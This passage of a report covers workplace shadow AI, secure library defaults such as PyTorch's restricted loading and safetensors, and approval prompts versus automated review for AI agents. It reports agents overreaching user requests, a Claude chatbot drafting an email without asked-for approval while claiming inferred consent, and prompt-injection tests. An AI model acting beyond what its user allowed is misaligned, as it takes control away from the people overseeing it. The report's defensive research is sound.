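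Differences in who answered could account for much of the gap. A fourth survey, by the IT supplier TrustedTech, found that 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of employees below them, as Help Net Security reported in *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. The overall figure was 48%, almost the same as BlackFog's. But TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* describes a sample split evenly by seniority, so the 48% is the average of the two groups. In a company where one employee in ten is a decision-maker, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 34%.

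Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. Lenovo counted people working outside IT's governance, while BlackFog asked about tools the employer had not approved. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI and only 22% rely exclusively on their employer's tools. So more than half use other tools at least sometimes, though their employers may not mind. Employees who have never heard of a policy also can't say reliably whether they are breaking it.

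Some employees also hide their use of AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world, in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI and 44% admitted using it against their organisation's policies. The insurer would therefore learn more from an anonymous question that avoids the word "unapproved", such as "Which AI tools did you use for work last week, and for what?" It can compare the answers with its network records, which miss AI use on personal phones.

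Several results suggest that shadow AI is a sign of friction. In the 48,000-person study, 70% of employees who used AI relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer. In a survey of American employees by the news site Cybernews, 52% had approved tools but only 33% said these fully met their needs, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. BlackFog found that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

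Friction is probably only part of the explanation, though. Executives use unapproved tools most, even though they can usually get access to whatever they ask for. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of the most senior staff thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. The insurer may need to make the risk clearer to executives, since easier access would change little for them.

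### Do bans or approved tools reduce unapproved use?

Few employers now ban AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2024 for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Employers encouraged chatbot use for 43% of these workers, allowed it for 21% and prohibited it for about 6%. In America, under 7% of workers who use AI say their employer discourages it, according to PYMNTS's *Employers Encourage AI at Work, With or Without Guardrails*.

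Restrictions do seem to deter some people from using AI. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) reports that Danish workers in an earlier survey of 18,000 often said employer restrictions kept them from using ChatGPT. *Shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, a blog post by the training company Section, reports that 43% of knowledge workers at companies that banned AI used it regularly, compared with 64% at companies with no stated position. This is weak evidence that a ban lowers use, because companies that ban AI may differ in other ways. The figures also suggest that much unapproved use continues under a ban.

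Some employees use AI where their employer can't see it. Three of the blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) said they kept AI off their work devices and used it on a personal laptop instead. They had more to lose than most people, because some of their tasks were much slower without AI. Butler asserts that bans tend to push AI use further out of view, but gives no data.

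Italy provided a larger test when it blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block rose significantly. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the loss in the first week at only 8.7%, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Searches for "VPN", a common way around such a block, rose during the ban and fell back when it ended. A national block is an imperfect guide to a workplace ban, because an employer can dismiss people who evade its rules.

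The evidence on approved alternatives is weaker. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 83% of workers used chatbots when their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% of similar workers without encouragement. But these figures count all chatbot use, so the extra users could have adopted the approved tool while others kept using their own. None of these studies counted unapproved use before and after an employer supplied a good alternative. The insurer could make this comparison itself by giving the tool to some teams a month before the others.

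### Shortening the approval queue

Butler blames much of shadow AI in government on long approval cycles, since consumer tools are available immediately. A deployer can shorten the approval queue without giving up its checks by approving a class of low-risk uses in advance.

Suppose the insurer requires a separate review whenever an employee wants to use the approved tool for a new purpose, such as drafting a job advert. The numbers here are invented. The employee spends 45 minutes on a risk form, the manager spends 10 minutes reading it, and a privacy reviewer and a security reviewer spend 30 minutes each. The employee waits eight working days for an answer. At 120 requests a month, this process takes 230 hours of staff time each month.

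The insurer reviews its old requests and finds that 90 of the 120 involved no personal data, sent nothing outside the company without a person reading it first, and played no part in decisions about a customer or employee. Reviewers had approved nearly all of them unchanged. The insurer now lets employees confirm those three points on a two-minute form and start at once, in a workspace that always masks customers' names. These uses don't need customers' names, so the masking doesn't hinder their work.

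| Check | Full review | Pre-approved route |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the vendor's contract and security | Once, for the tool | Once, for the tool |
| Login and record of use | Yes | Yes |
| Masking of customers' names | On, but staff can turn it off | On and locked |
| Questions to the employee | 45 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Manager and two reviewers read the request first | Always | Never |
| Reviewer examines the actual use afterwards | Never | One use in ten, 20 minutes each |

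The short forms take 3 hours a month, the spot checks take another 3, and full reviews of the other 30 requests take 57.5, for a total of 63.5 hours instead of 230. Ninety employees no longer wait eight days, and the reviewers have more time for the requests that carry real risk.

The insurer no longer has a person review low-risk uses before they begin. If employees wrongly confirm the three points in 5% of cases, four or five risky uses a month will start without review, and the spot checks will catch about one every two months. That is enough to estimate the error rate over time but not to stop individual mistakes, so the insurer has to rely mainly on the locked masking for protection. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the expected-harm calculation, including how many of those 90 people used to open the free chatbot while they waited.

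The complaint summary fails the test because complaints contain a lot of personal data. But if 12 of the remaining 30 requests come from complaint handlers who want to do the same thing, the insurer can review that use once for the whole team. This would save a further 21 hours, and the next complaint handler wouldn't have to wait.

### Making faults easy to report

Staff also need an easy way to report that a tool has leaked something or given a dangerous answer. Otherwise the easiest response is to close the window and say nothing. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026) is about the public's complaints to government, but much of its advice suits an incident form. It recommends asking only for what the people handling the complaint need to get started, putting the link where people will see it, and having outsiders test the form by lodging a complaint.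 When TAFE NSW, a public training provider, let people choose a category for their complaint, its system could send 25% of complaints straight to the right team.

For the insurer, this could mean a button inside the approved tool that automatically records the time and the tool's version, so the employee only has to describe what went wrong. It shouldn't automatically copy the conversation into the report, since that could spread the leaked data further. Mistakes made in the free chatbot need another channel, such as a phone number. They are also harder to report because the employee has to admit to breaking a rule. The NSW guide suggests telling people that a complaint will not be held against them. The insurer could make the same promise for accidental leaks that staff report promptly, while keeping the right to act on deliberate ones.

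People also need to hear what happened to their report. At the company Kirlappos and colleagues studied, eight employees said the security concerns they raised seemed to go unnoticed. One had pointed out that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files. The researchers warn that managers may take a lack of complaints as proof that all is well, when staff have just found their own way around the problem. If reports increase after the insurer shortens the form, the most likely reason is that people have started reporting faults they used to keep to themselves.

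## Safe defaults for developers who build with AI

Developers, like the employees who use their tools, tend to take the easiest route. A programmer at the insurer who writes a new complaint summariser makes few deliberate security decisions. A software library determines how the program opens a model file, the model provider determines whether a filter checks the answers, and the company's platform determines what goes into the log. The programmer will often copy the shortest example that works and leave the default settings unchanged.

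A library's default can reach far more people than one company's policy. Hugging Face runs the largest public site for sharing AI models and maintains Transformers, a library for running them. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that the library is installed more than 3 million times a day.

### Making the safe route the developer's easiest route

The first step is to make the safe call the shortest one to write. Google did this for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker use unchecked text in a web page to run code in other people's browsers. Google explains in a submission to NIST, the American standards agency, that its framework uses data types to keep unchecked text out of places where it could do damage. The functions that write to a page accept only text of the checked type, so a program that passes them raw text won't compile. *If It's Not Secure, It Should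 Not Compile* (2021) describes how the company replaced risky browser functions with secure ones. The insurer could offer its programmers a function, `summarise(complaint)`, that automatically masks the customer's name, calls the approved model and records the use.

Some programs will need the risky operation, so the next step is to give it an explicit, ugly name. A programmer who needs the customer's name in the text might have to write `summarise_with_customer_name_exposed(complaint, reason="...")`. Few people would type that by accident, and a security reviewer can find every use with one search. Google similarly labels the parts of its code that skip the safety checks, and reports that developers use them very rarely and that a specialist must review each use.

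A setting's name is a much weaker warning without review or a safe alternative. Some models on sharing sites come with their own Python code, which runs on the user's computer if they set `trust_remote_code=True`. That name is fairly explicit, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running such code implies. Many new model designs also cannot work without this code, so a developer who refuses to run it has to find another model or rebuild the design by hand. Developers are therefore likely to copy the setting from the instructions as a matter of routine.

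A designer should ship the system with no access granted, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. An AI agent would start with no passwords or keys and receive only those its task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to issue short-lived credentials for a particular task and resource instead of long-lived or shared ones. Arranging this by hand is a lot of work for a programmer, while pasting in a permanent key takes seconds.

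A company needs a supported internal way for developers to build with AI, with access control and logging already built in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) identifies the harness as a natural place for these controls. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so every action the agent takes passes through it. The brief also describes directories of vetted tools and a sandbox, an isolated environment where developers can test other tools before they touch real data. OpenAI recommends that the log connect each action to the person who started the task, the agent that carried it out and the result.

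In an invented example, a programmer at an insurer could call the model provider directly with a personal key and get a first summary in ten minutes. Writing the masking, logging and access checks by hand would add two days. Most programmers will compare an internal route that takes an hour with the ten-minute direct call, not with the two days of extra work. The platform team should include both routes in a sludge audit and repeat it as new models appear, because programmers will leave a route that offers only last year's model, even if its logging is good.

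### How PyTorch changed its loading function

PyTorch is a library for building and running AI models. To open a saved model, a developer writes `torch.load("model.pt")`. Before version 2.6, that line read the file with pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any Python function. An attacker can add instructions that call the function for running system commands, for example to send the attacker the passwords on the machine. The command runs while the file is loading, before the developer uses the model.

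PyTorch had offered a restricted mode since 2022, under the setting `weights_only=True`. In this mode a file can rebuild the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and some basic types of data, but cannot fetch other functions. The mode was off by default, so developers had to turn it on themselves. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced that the default would change, and cited the recent case of a ByteDance intern who had sabotaged the company's training runs by hiding code in model files as an example of the danger. PyTorch had been warning users since version 2.4, and made the restricted mode the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

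Files that held only weights kept working, but files that held a whole model object now failed. Files with other kinds of data, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, worked only after the developer had added the necessary functions to a list of permitted ones. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the problem was among the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. Of the 1,426 repositories the researchers could examine, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that needed a function the restricted mode blocks. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

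Any one model would probably load, but developers try several. A developer who picked five repositories at random from that sample would have about a 57% chance (1 − 0.846⁵) of getting at least one with a model that wouldn't load.

The error message listed two ways to proceed, with a warning to do so only if the developer trusted the file's source. The first was to set `weights_only` to `False`, which would "likely succeed" but could let the file run code. The developer who started the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model* had already put one NumPy function on the permitted list and still got the error. The unsafe fix required changing only one word, while the safe one required finding the next missing function, and perhaps another after it.

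Some projects adapted to restricted loading, and others turned it off. The maintainers of onnxruntime, a program for running models, changed two of their scripts to prefer it (*Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*). In March 2025, gimdonghui's *Fix* added `weights_only=False` to a text-to-speech library so that it would work with PyTorch 2.6. The text-processing library flair also turns restricted loading off in its loading function, because its models need functions that PyTorch does not permit. Kellas and colleagues attribute such changes to convenience and pressure from users. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects adapted and how many turned the restriction off.

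When a library's maintainers opt out of a safe default, they do so for all their users. For example, flair overrides PyTorch's safe default with an unsafe one, so developers who call flair's loading function lose that protection without seeing PyTorch's warning or choosing to ignore it.

PyTorch lets organisations overrule code that asks for unrestricted loading. According to PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables* (2025), an administrator can set a variable on a computer that forces restricted loading. An opposite variable turns the restriction off but, by design, only where the code doesn't specify either mode. The insurer could set the first variable on every machine that handles customer files.

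In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even if developers had asked for the restricted mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, dates the disclosure to 18 April 2025 and rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Version 2.6 had already fixed it, but anyone who put off the upgrade to avoid broken model files kept both the flaw and the old default.

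### The part played by safetensors

Restricted loading makes a dangerous format safer to open, but the safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, has no place for instructions at all. A safetensors file contains only a short description of the data and the numbers themselves. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the software, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the results allowed the three organisations behind the audit to make the format their default.

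Existing models still had to be converted to safetensors. Hugging Face built a tool that converts a model and sends the result to its owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept with a click. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that owners had accepted 13.9% of these requests and that 83.5% remained open. In a separate sample of 1,032 older repositories, 95.7% of the commits that added safetensors files came through the tool. Few owners, then, converted a model on their own initiative, and most didn't respond even when the conversion had been done for them.

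Some developers reported that models converted to safetensors crashed or performed worse, and several wanted to test the new file before accepting it. Others didn't see the point of the format, or liked it mainly because it loads faster. Owners also didn't have to delete their old PyTorch files, and 98.7% of the repositories that adopted safetensors kept them, so a program that looks for the old file would still find it.

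Progress was quicker once the software no longer left the choice to developers. By April 2026, safetensors was the default format for models on Hugging Face's site, and its developers were working with the PyTorch team to build it into PyTorch's core library, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Version 5 of Transformers removed the option of saving a model as a pickle file. This broke the export function in LlamaFactory, a popular tool for adapting language models, because its code still passed the old setting. alm0stsurely's *The Breaking Change* (2026) describes the repair as small.

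Newer models seem to rely on pickle less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues had found them in 44.9% of popular repositories of any age. The two figures don't show that pickle use fell that far across all popular repositories, because the later study left out older ones, where most of the old files are. The 9.3% also includes models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, one of which is downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

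Both studies show that fewer new models need the dangerous format, which ought to reduce the opportunities for an attack, but neither counted attacks before and after the defaults changed. A model in safetensors format can still require `trust_remote_code`, which runs code written by the model's author.

### Evidence that safe defaults reduce flaws

Google has better evidence on outcomes, though it comes from ordinary software. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that building protections into the company's libraries and tools nearly eliminated some common classes of defect across hundreds of applications and thousands of developers. Google is reporting on its own programme, however, and few companies can rewrite their libraries and require everyone to use them.

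The numbers are more detailed for Android, Google's phone operating system. Programs written in C and C++ can read or write parts of memory that they shouldn't, and attackers exploit these mistakes to take over devices. The compiler for a newer language, Rust, rejects most of this code. Programmers must put operations that the compiler cannot check in blocks marked `unsafe`, which contain about 4% of Android's Rust code. Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 as its developers wrote more of their new code in Rust (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these flaws made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time.

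Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has about a thousand times fewer of these flaws per line. The estimate compares a single flaw, which the team caught before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust with roughly 1,000 flaws per million lines of C and C++. A rate calculated from one flaw is very uncertain, but chance alone could hardly explain the difference. Even at a true rate of 1.1 flaws per million lines, near the top of the range consistent with one flaw, Rust would still have about 900 times fewer. The age of the code is a more serious problem, since researchers have had decades to find flaws in the C and C++ and only a few years to look at the Rust.

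The safe language also saved time. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and Android's developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams chose the language for each job, so some of the gap may reflect easier jobs, but many of the developers used both languages, and the comparison matched changes by size. Few security measures give developers a benefit they notice every day, and this benefit probably made it easier to persuade teams to switch.

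The results are less encouraging for leaked passwords and access keys. Developers often publish these "secrets" in their code by mistake. In February 2024 the code-hosting site GitHub began blocking uploads to all public projects by default if they contained recognisable secrets, after detecting more than a million leaks in the first eight weeks of that year. The developer can remove the secret or override the block. Yet GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-detection software, counted about 23.8 million new secrets in public GitHub projects in 2024, 25% more than in 2023. GitHub was also growing, so leaks might have risen further without the block. But the block misses many secrets, such as ordinary passwords, because they have no recognisable format.

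### Servers that are one setting away from open

Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, shows how a safe default can fail. By default, it accepts requests only from the same machine, but it requires no password. A developer who changes that setting to reach the model from a second computer may also expose it to the whole internet.

Many people have evidently exposed their Ollama servers to the internet. In September 2025, Cisco Talos found more than 1,100 exposed servers in a short search, and about a fifth of them had models that anyone could use. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed machines in 130 countries, counted over most of a year. The second search was far longer and wider, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure growth.

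People who run a model server often have a good reason to connect to it from elsewhere, so its designers should make it require a password as soon as it accepts outside connections. The insurer's platform could also require a password for any model that a team wants to share.

### Content filters for developers

Developers who use a model through an API, which lets their program send requests to the provider, inherit the provider's choice about content filters. In late 2025, the main providers' defaults differed. Microsoft's Azure service filtered violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content at a medium level by default, and customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off completely. Google let developers adjust four similar filters in its Gemini API and left them off by default for its newest models, though it always blocked some material, such as content that endangers children.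 OpenAI offered a free moderation tool, but developers had to send text to it themselves. The models available from all three providers were also trained to refuse some requests.

A programmer who moved the complaint summariser from Azure to Gemini could therefore lose a layer of filtering without deciding to. Providers also change these settings when they release new models. It is safer to write the chosen filtering level into the code, even when it matches the current default, and to retest it after each model change.

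A stricter filter level isn't always better for the insurer. Customers write in about assaults, fatal accidents and suicides, and a filter that blocks those complaints will give the programmer a reason to turn all the filters off. The internal route could set a looser level for complaint handling and keep the stricter one for a public chatbot.

### Official demands for secure defaults

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to supply them in a secure default configuration, unless a maker and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. A duty to report exploited vulnerabilities starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. Companies that sell packaged AI products will usually have to comply. Much free software developed outside any business is exempt, and so are most purely online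 services, so many model APIs will fall outside the Act.

American policy has relied on persuasion. In 2023, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published its Secure by Design guidance, asking vendors to ship products with the important protections switched on at no extra charge. From May 2024, companies could also sign a voluntary pledge.

In January 2026 ETSI, a European standards body, announced EN 304 223, a standard specifically for AI. Its baseline security requirements include limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. The standard isn't binding by itself, but the insurer can write it into a contract with a vendor. That may change the vendor's defaults more effectively than asking staff to change them afterwards.

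### Do closed defaults drive developers away?

Developers sometimes object that a closed default only annoys people. They expect beginners to give up when their first program fails, and everyone else to switch the protection off in the first week.

There is little evidence for or against the fear about beginners. The forum post about PyTorch's error shows that a closed default can leave someone stuck, but people who give up rarely write to explain why. Daily installations of Transformers grew from about 20,000 when version 4 appeared to more than 3 million five years later, while the software around it moved towards safetensors. The AI boom accounts for most of that growth, so the increase shows only that the safer format didn't prevent growth. Android's developers had an easier time in the safer language, but they were professionals with colleagues to ask.

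The claim that people switch protections off has better support. Flair and the text-to-speech library both did so because their models needed functions that the restricted mode refused. People would be less likely to switch off the default if it refused less, and Kellas and colleagues built a loader to test this. It reads a library's source code, identifies the functions that library's models legitimately need, and permits only those. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. The harmless models that failed included most of those for one popular family of image-recognition models.

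Developers who turn the restriction off have to rely on scanners that look for suspicious files. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. After a few false alarms, many people will probably stop reading the warnings.

To prepare for opt-outs, the insurer can test a more restrictive default on its existing programs for a month before enforcing it, blocking nothing but recording what would have failed, and fix the common cases. The error message should begin with the safe fix and give the exact line to paste, with every missing function included. If a programmer still has to turn the protection off, the exception should cover one file, carry a reason and expire after, say, 90 days. It should not go into a shared function, where the next team would inherit it without knowing.

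## Approval prompts and permissions for AI agents

Safe code libraries keep attackers out of a program, but an AI agent can also do damage with access it was given on purpose. Suppose the insurer gives its complaint handlers an agent that reads the complaint, drafts a reply, pays small refunds and sends the letter. Each step is part of the job, but any of them could go wrong. For instance, the agent could send one customer's details to another. The insurer has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking for approval.

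The usual default has been the *approval prompt*, a request that a person allow or refuse one action before it happens. Prompts prevent an agent from acting without someone's consent, but each one takes time, and people develop *approval fatigue*, reading prompts less carefully as they repeat, much as they do with browser security warnings.

### Six ways to control an agent

The agent can ask for approval before every action, or it can present a plan for the whole task and ask once. The insurer can also set *standing rules*, which allow a whole class of actions in advance, refuse it, or require the agent to ask. A sandbox limits what the agent's actions can reach. In *automated review*, a model instead of a person allows or blocks each action. The agent can also use all the access it has without asking.

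| Design | What it costs the user | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | An interruption at each step | Anything a prompt covers, if the person reads and understands it |
| Ask about a plan | One longer read per task | Against a wrong approach, but not against a step that departs from the plan |
| Standing rules | Time to write and revise them | Whatever a "never" rule covers |
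| Sandbox | Setting up access for each new tool, and some failed tasks | Everything outside the sandbox, but not the files inside it |
| Automated review | Little effort, but some harmless actions fail and the reasons may be unclear | Against most actions the model can recognise as harmful |
| Ask nothing | No effort until something goes wrong | Nothing |

Many products combine several of these controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. Users could limit the agent's reach in 16 of them, approve actions as they came up in 15, and write rules in 14. Wang and colleagues found none that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, was already offering a preview of such a check.

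Users often have little choice in how an agent asks for permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could not see or adjust much. In the Claude chatbot, a permission marked "Needs approval" did not always produce a prompt. The chatbot once created an email draft without asking and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. Deployers should test each setting before relying on its label.

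### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

The most detailed figures on approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which originally asked before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That doesn't prove they were careless, because if one request in a hundred were dangerous, perfect reviewers would approve 99%. A more telling figure is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they were evidently reading the plans. But people also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would stop.

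Many users had arranged not to see the prompts at all. Users started 25% of interactive sessions with prompts off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Some 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any code in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request among routine ones by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

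The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the refusal rate for automated review stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but part of it may occur because people who approve without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and so make up a larger share of the testers who get that far.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids that problem by following individual reviewers as they gained experience with code changes written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The agents' changes had not become smaller. Nor had the reviewers become more lenient in general, since their approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period. They may have learned, rightly, that the agents were reliable, but approval rates can't show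 whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

Even attentive reviewers would not settle every case, because they can disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### What a person adds to automated review

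A cautious deployer might want both checks, with a person approving whatever the automated review lets through. Anthropic's test shows how much this would have helped. It reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that automated review allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
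|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for automated review alone. The person would have to answer every remaining prompt to gain the extra 0.6 percentage points.

Combining two checks works best when they make different mistakes. Automated review allowed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers had been equally likely to refuse any dangerous command, they would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught 6. The commands that automated review allowed therefore probably tended to look harmless to people too. This result applies to people answering long runs of prompts, and someone who sees three a day may do much better.

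### How Anthropic changed the default

Anthropic calls its automated review *auto mode*. It released a preview on 24 March 2026 and made the feature available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a second model looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts.

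On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. People who had already chosen another default might see one prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise customers and developers using the API still had to opt in, which gave administrators time to review the change.

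On 22 October, Anthropic extended the auto mode default to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached their organisations. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and for the code editor VS Code in recent versions. Administrators can set a different default for everyone or turn auto mode off.

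By a rough calculation, the old default stopped few dangerous commands, and auto mode would stop far more. Suppose users ran a quarter of sessions without prompts and answered prompts in the rest as attentively as the testers did. They would stop about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%). If auto mode replaced the prompts and a quarter of sessions still ran unchecked, it would stop about 67% (0.75 × 89%). Neither percentage is precise, because the calculation combines a count of real sessions with the results of an experiment.

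The new default also takes less effort than the old one, so users have less reason to leave it. Anthropic reports that company users of auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. Those users had chosen the mode, and they may already have been heavier users.

### Limits of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic studied its own product and published the results to support a decision it had already made. The testers were also not working on their own code, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. However, people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Any such bias would have to be very large to reverse the result, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands as they did to match automated review.

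The published results also omit how often each check blocked harmless commands in this test, which matters because a check that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) provides some of the missing information. Automated review wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

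Anthropic's comparison of actual harm is weaker evidence than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those in which people approved actions themselves contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The data came only from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use it, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as the others, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

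The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that automated review is safer than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. His main worry is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test of this, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with every check off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the test shows little about what auto mode added.

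Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### When people write their own rules

Standing permission rules are meant to reduce interruptions while leaving the decision with the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

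In one group, people approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. People in the third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and using private information.

| | Ask about every action | Model allows some, person decides the rest | Standing rules |
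|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw (67%), compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Only 15 overreach actions ran because a rule had allowed them in advance.

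It isn't clear why people approved more after writing rules. The most cautious participants had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the prompts that remained. But this can't explain the whole gap, because when automatic decisions are counted, 60% of all overreach went through with standing rules, compared with 40% without them. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the danger when they wrote the rules, but Yan's experiment could not test that. Some participants joined the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among those who joined before it ended.

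An "ask" rule therefore only postpones the decision. The insurer could write the firm rules itself, such as one that bars the agent from opening the file of any customer who isn't part of the complaint. For the rules it leaves to staff, Yan suggests showing them examples of what an "ask" rule would send back to them, and how often.

In the group with automated review, the model identified all seven overreach actions but left the decision to the person, and people approved 46% of them. Auto mode instead blocks such actions first and may consult the user afterwards. If Yan's model had blocked everything it referred to the person, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the user needed, including the airport ride. Which approach is better depends on how much harm a wrongly blocked action does.

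### Why asking about every action worked better for Yan

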